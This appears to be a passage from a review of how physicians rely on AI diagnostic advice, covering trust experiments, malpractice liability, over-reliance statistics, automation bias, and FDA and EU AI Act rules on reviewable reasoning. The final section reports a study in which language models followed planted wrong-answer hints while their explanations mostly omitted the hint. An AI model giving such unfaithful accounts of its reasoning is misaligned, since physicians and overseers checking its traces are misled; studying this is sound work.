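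Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel, so the results apply more to nurses than to physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4, an ordinary language model without tools, had drafted beforehand. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and, on the same screen, rated how far they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. Then they learned whether it had been right, and won or lost points.

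After adjustment for other factors, average trust ratings on the seven-point scale were 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice. Participants accepted right advice 568 of 680 times (84%) and wrong advice 374 of 748 times (50%). They accepted half of the wrong advice even though the points rewarded rejecting it and the feedback showed them that the AI was wrong more often than right.

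The experiment is a limited test of whether trust guides action. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their decision. One of the three rating questions is about acting on the advice, so the trust score partly measures intention. Choudhury and colleagues did not analyse whether an individual who trusted a recommendation less was more likely to reject it. They also did not collect participants' answers before showing them the advice, so a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis may already have believed it, and neither RAIR nor RSR can be calculated.

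They suggest that people may accept advice they doubt because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. An exploratory analysis gives this some support. Participants' trust differed less between right and wrong advice on the cases they found harder, where they would most need to tell the two apart.

The dermatologists with a stronger general tendency to trust technology reported more trust in the AI, and those who reported more trust did rely on it more. The estimated effect was small and reflects differences between people. A trusting dermatologist may accept more advice, both right and wrong, which is why Küper and colleagues had expected trust to raise RAIR and lower RSR.

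### Liability for disagreeing with an AI

Some physicians may follow advice they don't trust because refusing it could increase their legal liability. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might view such a refusal. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist had missed a real abnormality in every version, but the researchers varied whether an AI had also looked at the scan and what it had found.

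*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports how participants judged a radiologist sued over a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the plaintiff when the case description mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, which involved a lung cancer that led to the patient's death, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

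The penalty applies when a doctor overrules an AI that turns out to be right. The experiment didn't test a case in which a doctor followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment, so it doesn't show that following an AI is always legally safer. But a radiologist reading a flagged scan doesn't yet know whether the flag is right. Wrongly dismissing it makes them look worse than if there had been no AI, while wrongly accepting it usually leads to another scan. Bernstein expects more "defensive medicine" of this kind. A radiologist who orders a follow-up scan because of a flag they consider false is relying on the AI without trusting it.

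Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, only a third of participants who learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong sided with the plaintiff. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right.

Reading the scan twice also reduced blame. In a follow-up experiment by the same research team, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist again found no bleed. Penn State says the hypothetical case was the same as before. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% blamed one who looked twice. In the earlier experiment, 56% blamed a radiologist who had no AI, so a second reading may remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with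 the AI, though the two experiments used separate groups of jurors.

The pressure to follow an AI may be weaker when its advice is unusual. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

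All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation of standard care than to reject it. On average, the American adults rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, and the German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose ends up giving a nonstandard one, so the low rating could be a penalty for unusual treatment rather than for defying the AI. This can be checked because some participants judged a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice, and others judged one who gave it against the AI's advice. The American adults rated the doctor who followed the AI 0.42 points higher, and the German physicians about 0.75 points higher. The German adults rated the two doctors almost the same. The AI's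 approval made the same treatment look more reasonable to two of the three groups.

German courts give great weight to independent medical experts, so doctors there strongly influence which decisions count as negligent. The German physicians' answers therefore suggest that the pressure doesn't depend on jurors naively trusting computers.

All of this evidence concerns how other people judge doctors, and none of the experiments measured whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors follow more advice. That fear is common, affecting over 52% of respondents in a survey of breast imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout* (2026). Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It is reasonable to expect that some doctors would decide close cases based on legal risk.

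None of the mock jurors saw a reasoning trace. In the asthma case, a trace would leave a record that the model had found a guideline against adenosine and that the doctor had seen it. A jury might hold this against a doctor who gave adenosine anyway, or it might accept a note explaining what was wrong with the search. A visible trace could therefore put more pressure on doctors to follow advice, even as it helps them check it.

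### Time pressure

The mock jurors' leniency toward a second reading does little for a radiologist who has no time for one. Any doctor with a reasoning trace to check can face the same problem. For the asthma patient, whose heart is beating 194 times a minute, opening the guideline might take several minutes. Her doctor may follow the advice, or fall back on habit and give adenosine, without forming much of a view of the reasoning. Time pressure plausibly weakens the link between trust and action, but there is little direct evidence for this.

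Choudhury and colleagues gave 34 participants unlimited time and another 34 only 45 seconds per case. The two groups accepted wrong advice almost equally often, 49.5% of the time without the limit and 50.5% with it. But the group with the limit ran out of time on 50 recommendations, which the researchers counted as rejections. Excluding those timeouts, that group accepted 54% of wrong advice and 89% of right advice, compared with 49% and 85% in the group without a limit.

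We would expect this pattern if hurried people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. But the two groups also read different cases, and 25 participants in the timed group had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 in the other. Excluding unanswered cases also removes the people who hesitated longest. Choudhury and colleagues rightly do not attribute any difference to the time limit. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases.

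### Advice with a human or an AI label

Experiments mostly find that labelling advice as coming from AI affects opinions more than actions. This suggests that trust in the source does not by itself determine reliance. If it did, physicians who think less of AI than of human colleagues would follow the same advice less often when it carried an AI label.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a summary by the researchers, describes an experiment in which radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine received accurate or inaccurate diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI or a fellow radiologist, so only the label differed. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice still made their diagnoses worse under either label, and it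 affected the other physicians even more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes the same discrepancy in earlier research, where people may rate AI advice below human advice and still follow both to the same degree.

More recent work with longer written advice has had similar results. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. They also rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's, so their opinions matched their actions. Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) likewise found that physicians were about equally satisfied with answers to real clinical questions whether or not they knew an AI had written them. The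 study measured only satisfaction, so the result does not directly show what the physicians would have done.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that the source of health advice had a small effect on how people who were not physicians judged it. Survey participants read a story in which a person received advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source explained about 3% of the variation in how credible participants found the advice, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person should take it.

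The X-ray experiment is the most informative of these for physicians because it recorded diagnoses and included wrong advice. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI did not visibly protect them when the advice was wrong. General suspicion of the source doesn't help a physician identify which recommendation to refuse, and a radiologist who has rated advice as mediocre still has the suggested diagnosis in mind while looking at the X-ray.

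## Over-reliance, and how it is counted

The radiologists whose diagnoses got worse after they read inaccurate advice were over-relying on it, whatever they thought of its source. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so even a careful doctor can over-rely, while a doctor who accepts correct advice without checking it has not over-relied. The measured rate depends on the denominator. The same 49 cases in the study by Yan and colleagues give a rate of 16%, 24% or 32%.

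### Bias, ignorance and reasonable deference

Suppose the asthma patient's doctor reads the answer from the model that has no tools and gives adenosine because of it. That is over-reliance, but we still don't know why the doctor accepted the advice.

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI is changing clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described the bias before medical researchers found it in clinical decision support. The doctor would show this bias by reading about the asthma in the chart and giving adenosine anyway because the computer recommended it. A doctor who never went back to the chart because the model's answer seemed complete might show it too. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites an argument by Skitka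 and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

A doctor can also accept wrong advice without any such bias. One who doesn't know that adenosine can tighten the airways would probably have believed a human colleague as well. Another may have seen the model get hundreds of heart rhythms right and sensibly stopped rechecking every answer, and so miss the one that is wrong. Doctors also reasonably act on laboratory results without repeating the test, even though a result occasionally comes from another patient's sample.

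Telling reasonable deference from bias requires knowing how accurate the adviser is, how accurate the physician is alone, and what evidence against the advice the physician could see. Few experiments provide all three. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

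That is a huge drop, and the radiologists could see the contrary evidence on the mammogram. But the researchers used the first ten cases to establish the system's credibility. A radiologist who reads about four in five mammograms correctly has some reason to defer to a system that has just got ten out of ten right, so the result probably reflects both bias and deference that the experiment encouraged.

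Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting a correct recommendation. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which AI alone outperformed humans, and adding a human to double-check it made the results significantly worse. It also reports that people distrust and override algorithmic advice in roughly 75% of studies, and that highly trained experts do so most. Simply rejecting more advice therefore replaces over-reliance with under-reliance, as it did for the dermatologists who mostly ignored their AI.

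### One set of cases, three rates

Yan and colleagues defined over-reliance as ranking a wrong answer first out of three, and AI aversion, the opposite error, as ranking a right answer second or last. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers. The counts below are for the agentic version of o3.

| Agentic answer | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 105 | 49 | 154 |
| Ranked second or last | 5 | 156 | 161 |
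| **Total** | **110** | **205** | **315** |

The 49 wrong answers that came first yield three different rates.

| Rate | Denominator | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 23.9% | The 205 wrong answers | When the system is wrong, how often does the physician rank its answer first? |
| 31.8% | The 154 answers ranked first | When the physician ranks its answer first, how often is it wrong? |
| 15.6% | All 315 cases | How often does a wrong answer from this system come first? |

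Yan and colleagues report the 23.9%, which is the right figure for judging whether physicians work as a safeguard, because it includes only the cases in which the agentic answer was wrong. The 31.8% is more relevant to a patient whose doctor has just adopted the agentic answer. A hospital estimating how many wrong answers would get through in total would need the 15.6%.

The last two rates depend heavily on how accurate the AI is. If a model got 80% of the 315 cases right, and physicians treated its right and wrong answers exactly as they treated o3's, they would still rank 23.9% of the wrong answers first. But with only 63 wrong answers, about 15 would come first, which is 6% of the answers ranked first and 5% of all cases. A hospital could therefore report a steep fall in accepted errors after buying a better model, even though its doctors had become no better at spotting mistakes.

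The physicians ranked 95% of the right agentic answers first and only 24% of the wrong ones, an encouraging result that Yan and colleagues hardly mention. Agentic answers ranked first were right 68% of the time, and those ranked second or last were right 3% of the time. The physicians' rankings were a much better guide to correctness than their preferences among the reasoning traces. Their own medical knowledge may explain this. Without their initial answers, the counts can't show how much the visible reasoning contributed.

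### Did the tools reduce over-reliance?

Without its tools, o3 was wrong in 245 cases, and the physicians ranked its answer first in 67 of them. That rate, about 27%, is 3.4 percentage points higher than the agentic version's. A standard way to judge such a gap is to divide it by the size of gap that chance typically produces. The calculation uses the rate for both versions together, which is 116 out of 450, or 0.258.

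$$z=\frac{0.273-0.239}{\sqrt{0.258\times 0.742\times\left(\frac{1}{205}+\frac{1}{245}\right)}}\approx 0.8$$

Researchers usually require a z of about 2 to call a difference statistically significant. If the tools made no difference to over-reliance, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The calculation treats the two sets of wrong answers as independent samples, which is not quite right because the physicians ranked both versions on the same cases. A paired test would account for this, but it would need case-by-case results that Yan and colleagues did not publish.

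They still conclude that the agentic model is significantly better at reducing both over-reliance and AI aversion. But their test adds the two kinds of error together, and most of the difference comes from under-reliance.

| Error | o3 with tools | o3 without tools | Fewer errors with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer ranked first | 49 of 205 | 67 of 245 | 18 |
| Right answer not ranked first | 5 of 110 | 37 of 70 | 32 |
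| **Either error** | **54 of 315** | **104 of 315** | **50** |

Even the 18 in the top row mostly reflect accuracy. The agentic version gave 40 fewer wrong answers, so physicians had fewer chances to accept one. If they had accepted its wrong answers at the same rate as those from o3 without tools, 56 would have come first. Better accuracy therefore explains about 11 of the 18, and a lower acceptance rate explains the other 7. Of the 50 errors that the tools appear to have prevented, only those 7 suggest that physicians got better at refusing wrong advice, and they could easily be due to chance.

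Dividing by the number of answers ranked first would have made the tools look far better, but the comparison is misleading. Of the 100 answers from o3 without tools that came first in this count (the ranking table has 101), 67 were wrong, compared with 49 of 154 for the agentic version. Since the physicians placed only five right agentic answers below first, the agentic answer must have been wrong in at least 95 of those 100 cases. It's no surprise that the version without tools often got the same cases wrong too.

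### What a forced ranking does to the count

When all three answers are wrong, the forced ranking still counts as over-reliance on one of the systems, although the physician might reject all three in a real clinic.

This could have happened often. The two versions of o3 were right in 110 and 70 cases. Even if they were never right about the same case, both were wrong in 135. GPT-4o's answer came first in only 60 cases overall, so a wrong answer from o3 came first in at least 75 of those 135. Those 75 make up most of the 116 cases of over-reliance that Yan and colleagues counted for the two versions. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4o was right, so it is unclear whether the physicians had a better option.

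Forced ranking distorts under-reliance in the other direction. Only one answer can come first, so if two are right, the physician is counted as distrusting one of them. A physician who thought both o3 answers were excellent but slightly preferred the agentic one would be counted as showing "aversion" to the other. All 37 cases of aversion to o3 without tools could have arisen because physicians ranked an equally good agentic answer first. The 53% rate may therefore be weak evidence of whether physicians distrust right answers from a model without tools.

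Ranking the answers at random would produce 33% over-reliance and 67% under-reliance for every system. So the 24% and 27% are both somewhat better than guessing, and neither is an estimate of how often a doctor would act on wrong advice.

The scoring can also miscount over-reliance. Each output could list up to five answers, and Gemini 3 Flash marked it right if the reference answer appeared anywhere on the list. An output that listed adenosine first and verapamil fourth would count as right, though a doctor who followed the first suggestion would give the asthma patient the wrong drug. The count would miss this dangerous case of over-reliance. With treatments, the scoring can also count over-reliance where there was none. Diltiazem is closely related to verapamil and also slows conduction through the heart, but a judge checking strictly for verapamil could mark it wrong. A physician who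 ranked diltiazem first would then appear to have over-relied, even though the advice was reasonable.

Researchers could count over-reliance more cleanly if physicians were able to reject every answer, but they would still have to decide what counts as accepting advice. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, but the error led to unnecessary drug treatment in only 10%.

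### Planted errors in three of six cases

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong and randomly assigning physicians to receive it. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

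Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, which shows no reasoning trace. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

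Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis, the average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none, so these scores include partial credit and are not the share of diagnoses that were right.

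The effect of an error on a single case was probably larger than 14 points, because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group, and the average covers all six cases, they must have scored about 62% on the three with errors, or 23 points lower. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors affected nobody else, the drop among physicians who read the flawed advice was about 33 points. Scores in the flawed group were also much more spread out, as expected if some physicians fully adopted an error while others caught it or never saw it.

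No group in the trial worked without AI, so we can't tell how much the planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Both arms in the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, could consult ChatGPT. If these physicians would have scored 85% without help, the errors lowered their scores substantially, but if they would have scored 62%, the flawed advice did no harm and only failed to help as good advice would have. Their unaided score was probably somewhere in between. The researchers also don't report what physicians answered before they saw the advice, so nobody can calculate relative self-reliance (RSR). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which recorded answers before and after the advice, reported an RSR of 64.6%.

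### Is this just the effect of wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors also do worse when a textbook has a misprint or a consultant is mistaken, but the textbook's effect isn't called "textbook bias". They add that how closely a physician scrutinizes an AI should depend on how well the AI performs relative to the physician.

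They are largely right about the name. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers must show that physicians give wrong advice more weight because it came from a machine. For that, Qazi and colleagues would have needed another group who received the same errors from a human colleague. The closest evidence is the chest X-ray experiment, where inaccurate advice did harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. If that holds for written diagnoses, a good part of what the trial measured would have happened with a human adviser too.

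Whatever the effect is called, the errors lowered the physicians' scores, even though the physicians had practised evaluating a language model's output, had other references at hand and were free to ignore ChatGPT. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes has the same problem whether the cause is a special deference to machines or the ordinary influence of advice. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because warnings about machines would do little if people are bad at discounting wrong information from anyone. Qazi's group has since tested a different kind of remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

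The argument about relative performance is also sound in principle, but these physicians couldn't easily have applied it. The advice was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases, which would justify a lot of scrutiny, but the physicians had no record of that performance. They had only each case and their general impression of ChatGPT, which they had formed on an unaltered version.

### When deference pays

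On some tasks, AI now performs so much better than a physician working alone that it is hard to criticise physicians for deferring to it. Microsoft published a comparison of this kind in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents to simulate a panel of doctors. It starts with the patient's first complaint, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of diagnoses as results come in. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the paper's main results.

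| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials, and those who worked without them were right on only 22% of the journal's cases. The system's elaborate panel contributed little to its lead. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt reached 78.9% on the same cases.

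A doctor who adopted MAI-DxO's diagnosis on every one of the journal's cases would accept all of its roughly 51 wrong diagnoses, an over-reliance rate of 100%. That doctor would also be right 83% of the time instead of 36%. An over-reliance rate doesn't measure how many right answers the doctor accepted along with the wrong ones, so it can't alone show that the doctor should have relied less.

The case for deference is strongest when doctor and AI disagree. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *p* the physician's, and suppose that their errors are independent. Among the cases where exactly one of them is right, the share in which it is the AI is

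$$\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+p(1-a)}.$$

When the AI and the physician disagree and one of them is right, the AI would be right 90% of the time on the journal's cases and 82% of the time on the emergency cases. The AI's share is higher still if both tend to get the same cases wrong. A generalist who disagrees with MAI-DxO should therefore usually accept its diagnosis, unless they have a specific reason to think it mistaken. The agentic o3 in the study by Yan and colleagues was right in only 35% of its cases. A physician who was right in half of those cases would be right in about two-thirds of such disagreements, and should usually keep their own diagnosis.

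The formula uses averages, but a physician often knows more about the particular case. A doctor who sees that the model never mentioned the asthma has reason to doubt this recommendation, however good the model is in general. The two possible mistakes may also differ in their consequences. Ordering one more test because of a wrong suggestion may do little harm, while giving a dangerous drug may do a great deal.

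Microsoft's comparison also has limits that matter when physicians decide whether to defer to the AI. Specialists or medical teams would usually handle cases like the journal's, but UA.News notes that the comparison did not include them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* points out that the study simulated cases and involved no consultations with real patients. The figures support deference by a generalist facing a puzzling diagnosis, but not by a cardiologist deciding how to treat a fast heart rhythm.

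An AI that is better on average may still be worse on the cases where doctors most want help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system is a machine-learning model trained on hospital records, and it gives no written reasoning. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments the original doctors had chosen. In cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, its advantage disappeared and it scored slightly worse than the doctors, though this difference could be due to chance. A doctor who deferred to the system in those cases because of its overall score would be over-relying on it.

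The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, after five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. So poor advice did not worsen these physicians' choices, which is evidence to weigh against the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

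Physicians did over-rely on the AI in some cases. Those who saw its recommendation chose that exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But many physicians chose a neighbouring plan instead, one step away in the amount of fluid or drug. When the advice was poor, these plans were far more often the best treatment than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient and choose a better plan. That is plausible, though the shift towards neighbouring plans under poor advice could have been due to chance. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would record these physicians as having rejected the advice, although it may well have influenced them.

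As medical AI improves, physicians have more reason to defer to it. A doctor who has seen a hundred right answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of harmful errors in medical advice from language models, warns that high accuracy can make physicians more likely to accept an error without noticing it.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians who defer to an adviser because of its record should defer less when that record turns bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a chance to notice a bad record. They recruited 105 physicians for one experiment and 118 for another through an online panel, and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI, described half the patients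 as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, it worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did nothing for either. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

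| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated ten fewer of the 30 patients with the "low sensitivity" label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five of those ten would have recovered because of it.

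The physicians' choices also made the label seem accurate to a physician who looked only at who recovered. Because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group. The same thing could happen in a hospital if doctors withheld a treatment from patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as unlikely to benefit.

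The physicians had a partial excuse for failing to learn this about the labels. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, and with numbers that small, recovery rates can differ by more than 25 points by chance. A physician who began with some faith in the AI could reasonably have kept some of it. Their belief that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. In the second experiment, the average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to reveal a strong effect if there had been one, and the two groups recovered at the same rate.

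Ratings for the "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, matching the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better and ignored how often untreated patients did, a mistake people also make without AI. But that mistake can't explain the effect of the label, which led the same physicians to rate the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, even though treated patients in that group recovered just as often.

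The label's effect may not have depended on its coming from an AI. Neither experiment included a group that received labels from a human expert. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. This fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information influences people whatever its source. After seeing all 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, but those who considered it more reliable did not treat noticeably more or fewer patients.

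Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have shown the same bias as everyone else, or may have sensibly followed the only guidance they had about an invented disease they knew nothing about. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these doctors whether the system was experimental. The researchers think a warning that it was experimental might have made the doctors take the outcomes more seriously, but they did not test this. Doctors in a real clinic know far more about their patients, which should help them notice a wrong label. But they usually wait much longer to learn what happened, and rarely see 60 patients with the same disease in a row.

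## The argument that visible reasoning is a safeguard

Doctors who rarely learn how their patients fared need some way to catch a wrong recommendation before they act on it. Displaying the AI's reasoning looks like an obvious solution. Senior doctors already supervise juniors this way. The junior presents the patient and explains the plan, and the senior can notice an omission, such as the patient's asthma. Agentic systems seem to offer a better check because they can also show their tool use. Yan and colleagues argue that this lets physicians inspect traceable evidence instead of having to believe an opaque model.

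For the display to stop a wrong recommendation, five things have to be true:

1. The trace reflects what produced the answer.
2. When the answer is wrong, the trace contains a sign of it.
3. The physician reads the trace.
4. The physician recognises the sign.
5. The physician then overrides the answer.

Each premise is plausible on its own. A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so the trace can at least influence the answer. Wrong conclusions often rest on an earlier mistake. Doctors learn to read case notes critically, and they are free to reject a computer's recommendation.

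### How moderate failures compound

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives 100 wrong answers and each premise holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier premises held.

| Premise | Wrong answers still on course to be caught |
|---|---|
| The trace reflects what produced the answer | 80 |
| It contains a sign of the error | 64 |
| The physician reads it | 51 |
| The physician recognises the sign | 41 |
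| The physician overrides the answer | 33 |

Although each step works fairly well, the display catches only a third of the errors. If each step worked 95% of the time, the display would catch 77 of the 100 errors. To catch 90, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

The displayed reasoning may account for fewer than 33 of the rejected wrong answers. A doctor who knows that adenosine is risky in asthma would refuse it without seeing any reasoning, so the 33 should be compared with the number of wrong answers that physicians reject when they see only the answer. The example also leaves out any right answers that physicians would reject by mistake.

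### Reviewable reasons in American and European law

American law relies on a similar idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, software must work with medical information such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must also support a professional's decision and be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

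The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not legally binding. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies. It also advises them to identify sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and to point out missing or unexpected patient data. The most relevant information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader.

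The FDA also warns that automation bias can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. It says the bias increases in urgent situations, when there is too little time to consider other information. For this reason, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent review requirement, however well the developer explains the software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance placed this limit under a different requirement. The law firm thinks the change makes little practical difference, and notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

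A product built to do what o3 did for the asthma patient would not qualify for exemption from device regulation, both because it would read an ECG and because it would advise on an emergency. It could still be sold as a regulated device. By contrast, the FDA's examples of software that can qualify include an alert that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta blocker.

The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether their display is usable, but it does not ask for evidence that physicians catch more wrong recommendations when they review the basis for them. The law therefore ensures that physicians have the material for a review, but largely assumes that premises 3 to 5 are true.

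The EU's AI Act puts more weight on the person doing the checking. *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may do little to prevent the bias. In the trial by Qazi's group, physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically still scored lower when that output contained planted errors.

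Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, a group that includes medical devices, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. The final obligations could be lighter. The regulation lets the European Commission limit Article 14 where product law protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify those cases by August 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

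### Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can judge it from the text alone, because a model can write an orderly justification for an answer it reached another way. Researchers therefore test it by altering something, such as a word in the question or a step in the reasoning, and observing how the trace and the answer change.

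In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They asked each model for an answer and a step-by-step explanation, without giving it tools. In one experiment they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong. Gemini chose the wrong option named in the hint 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

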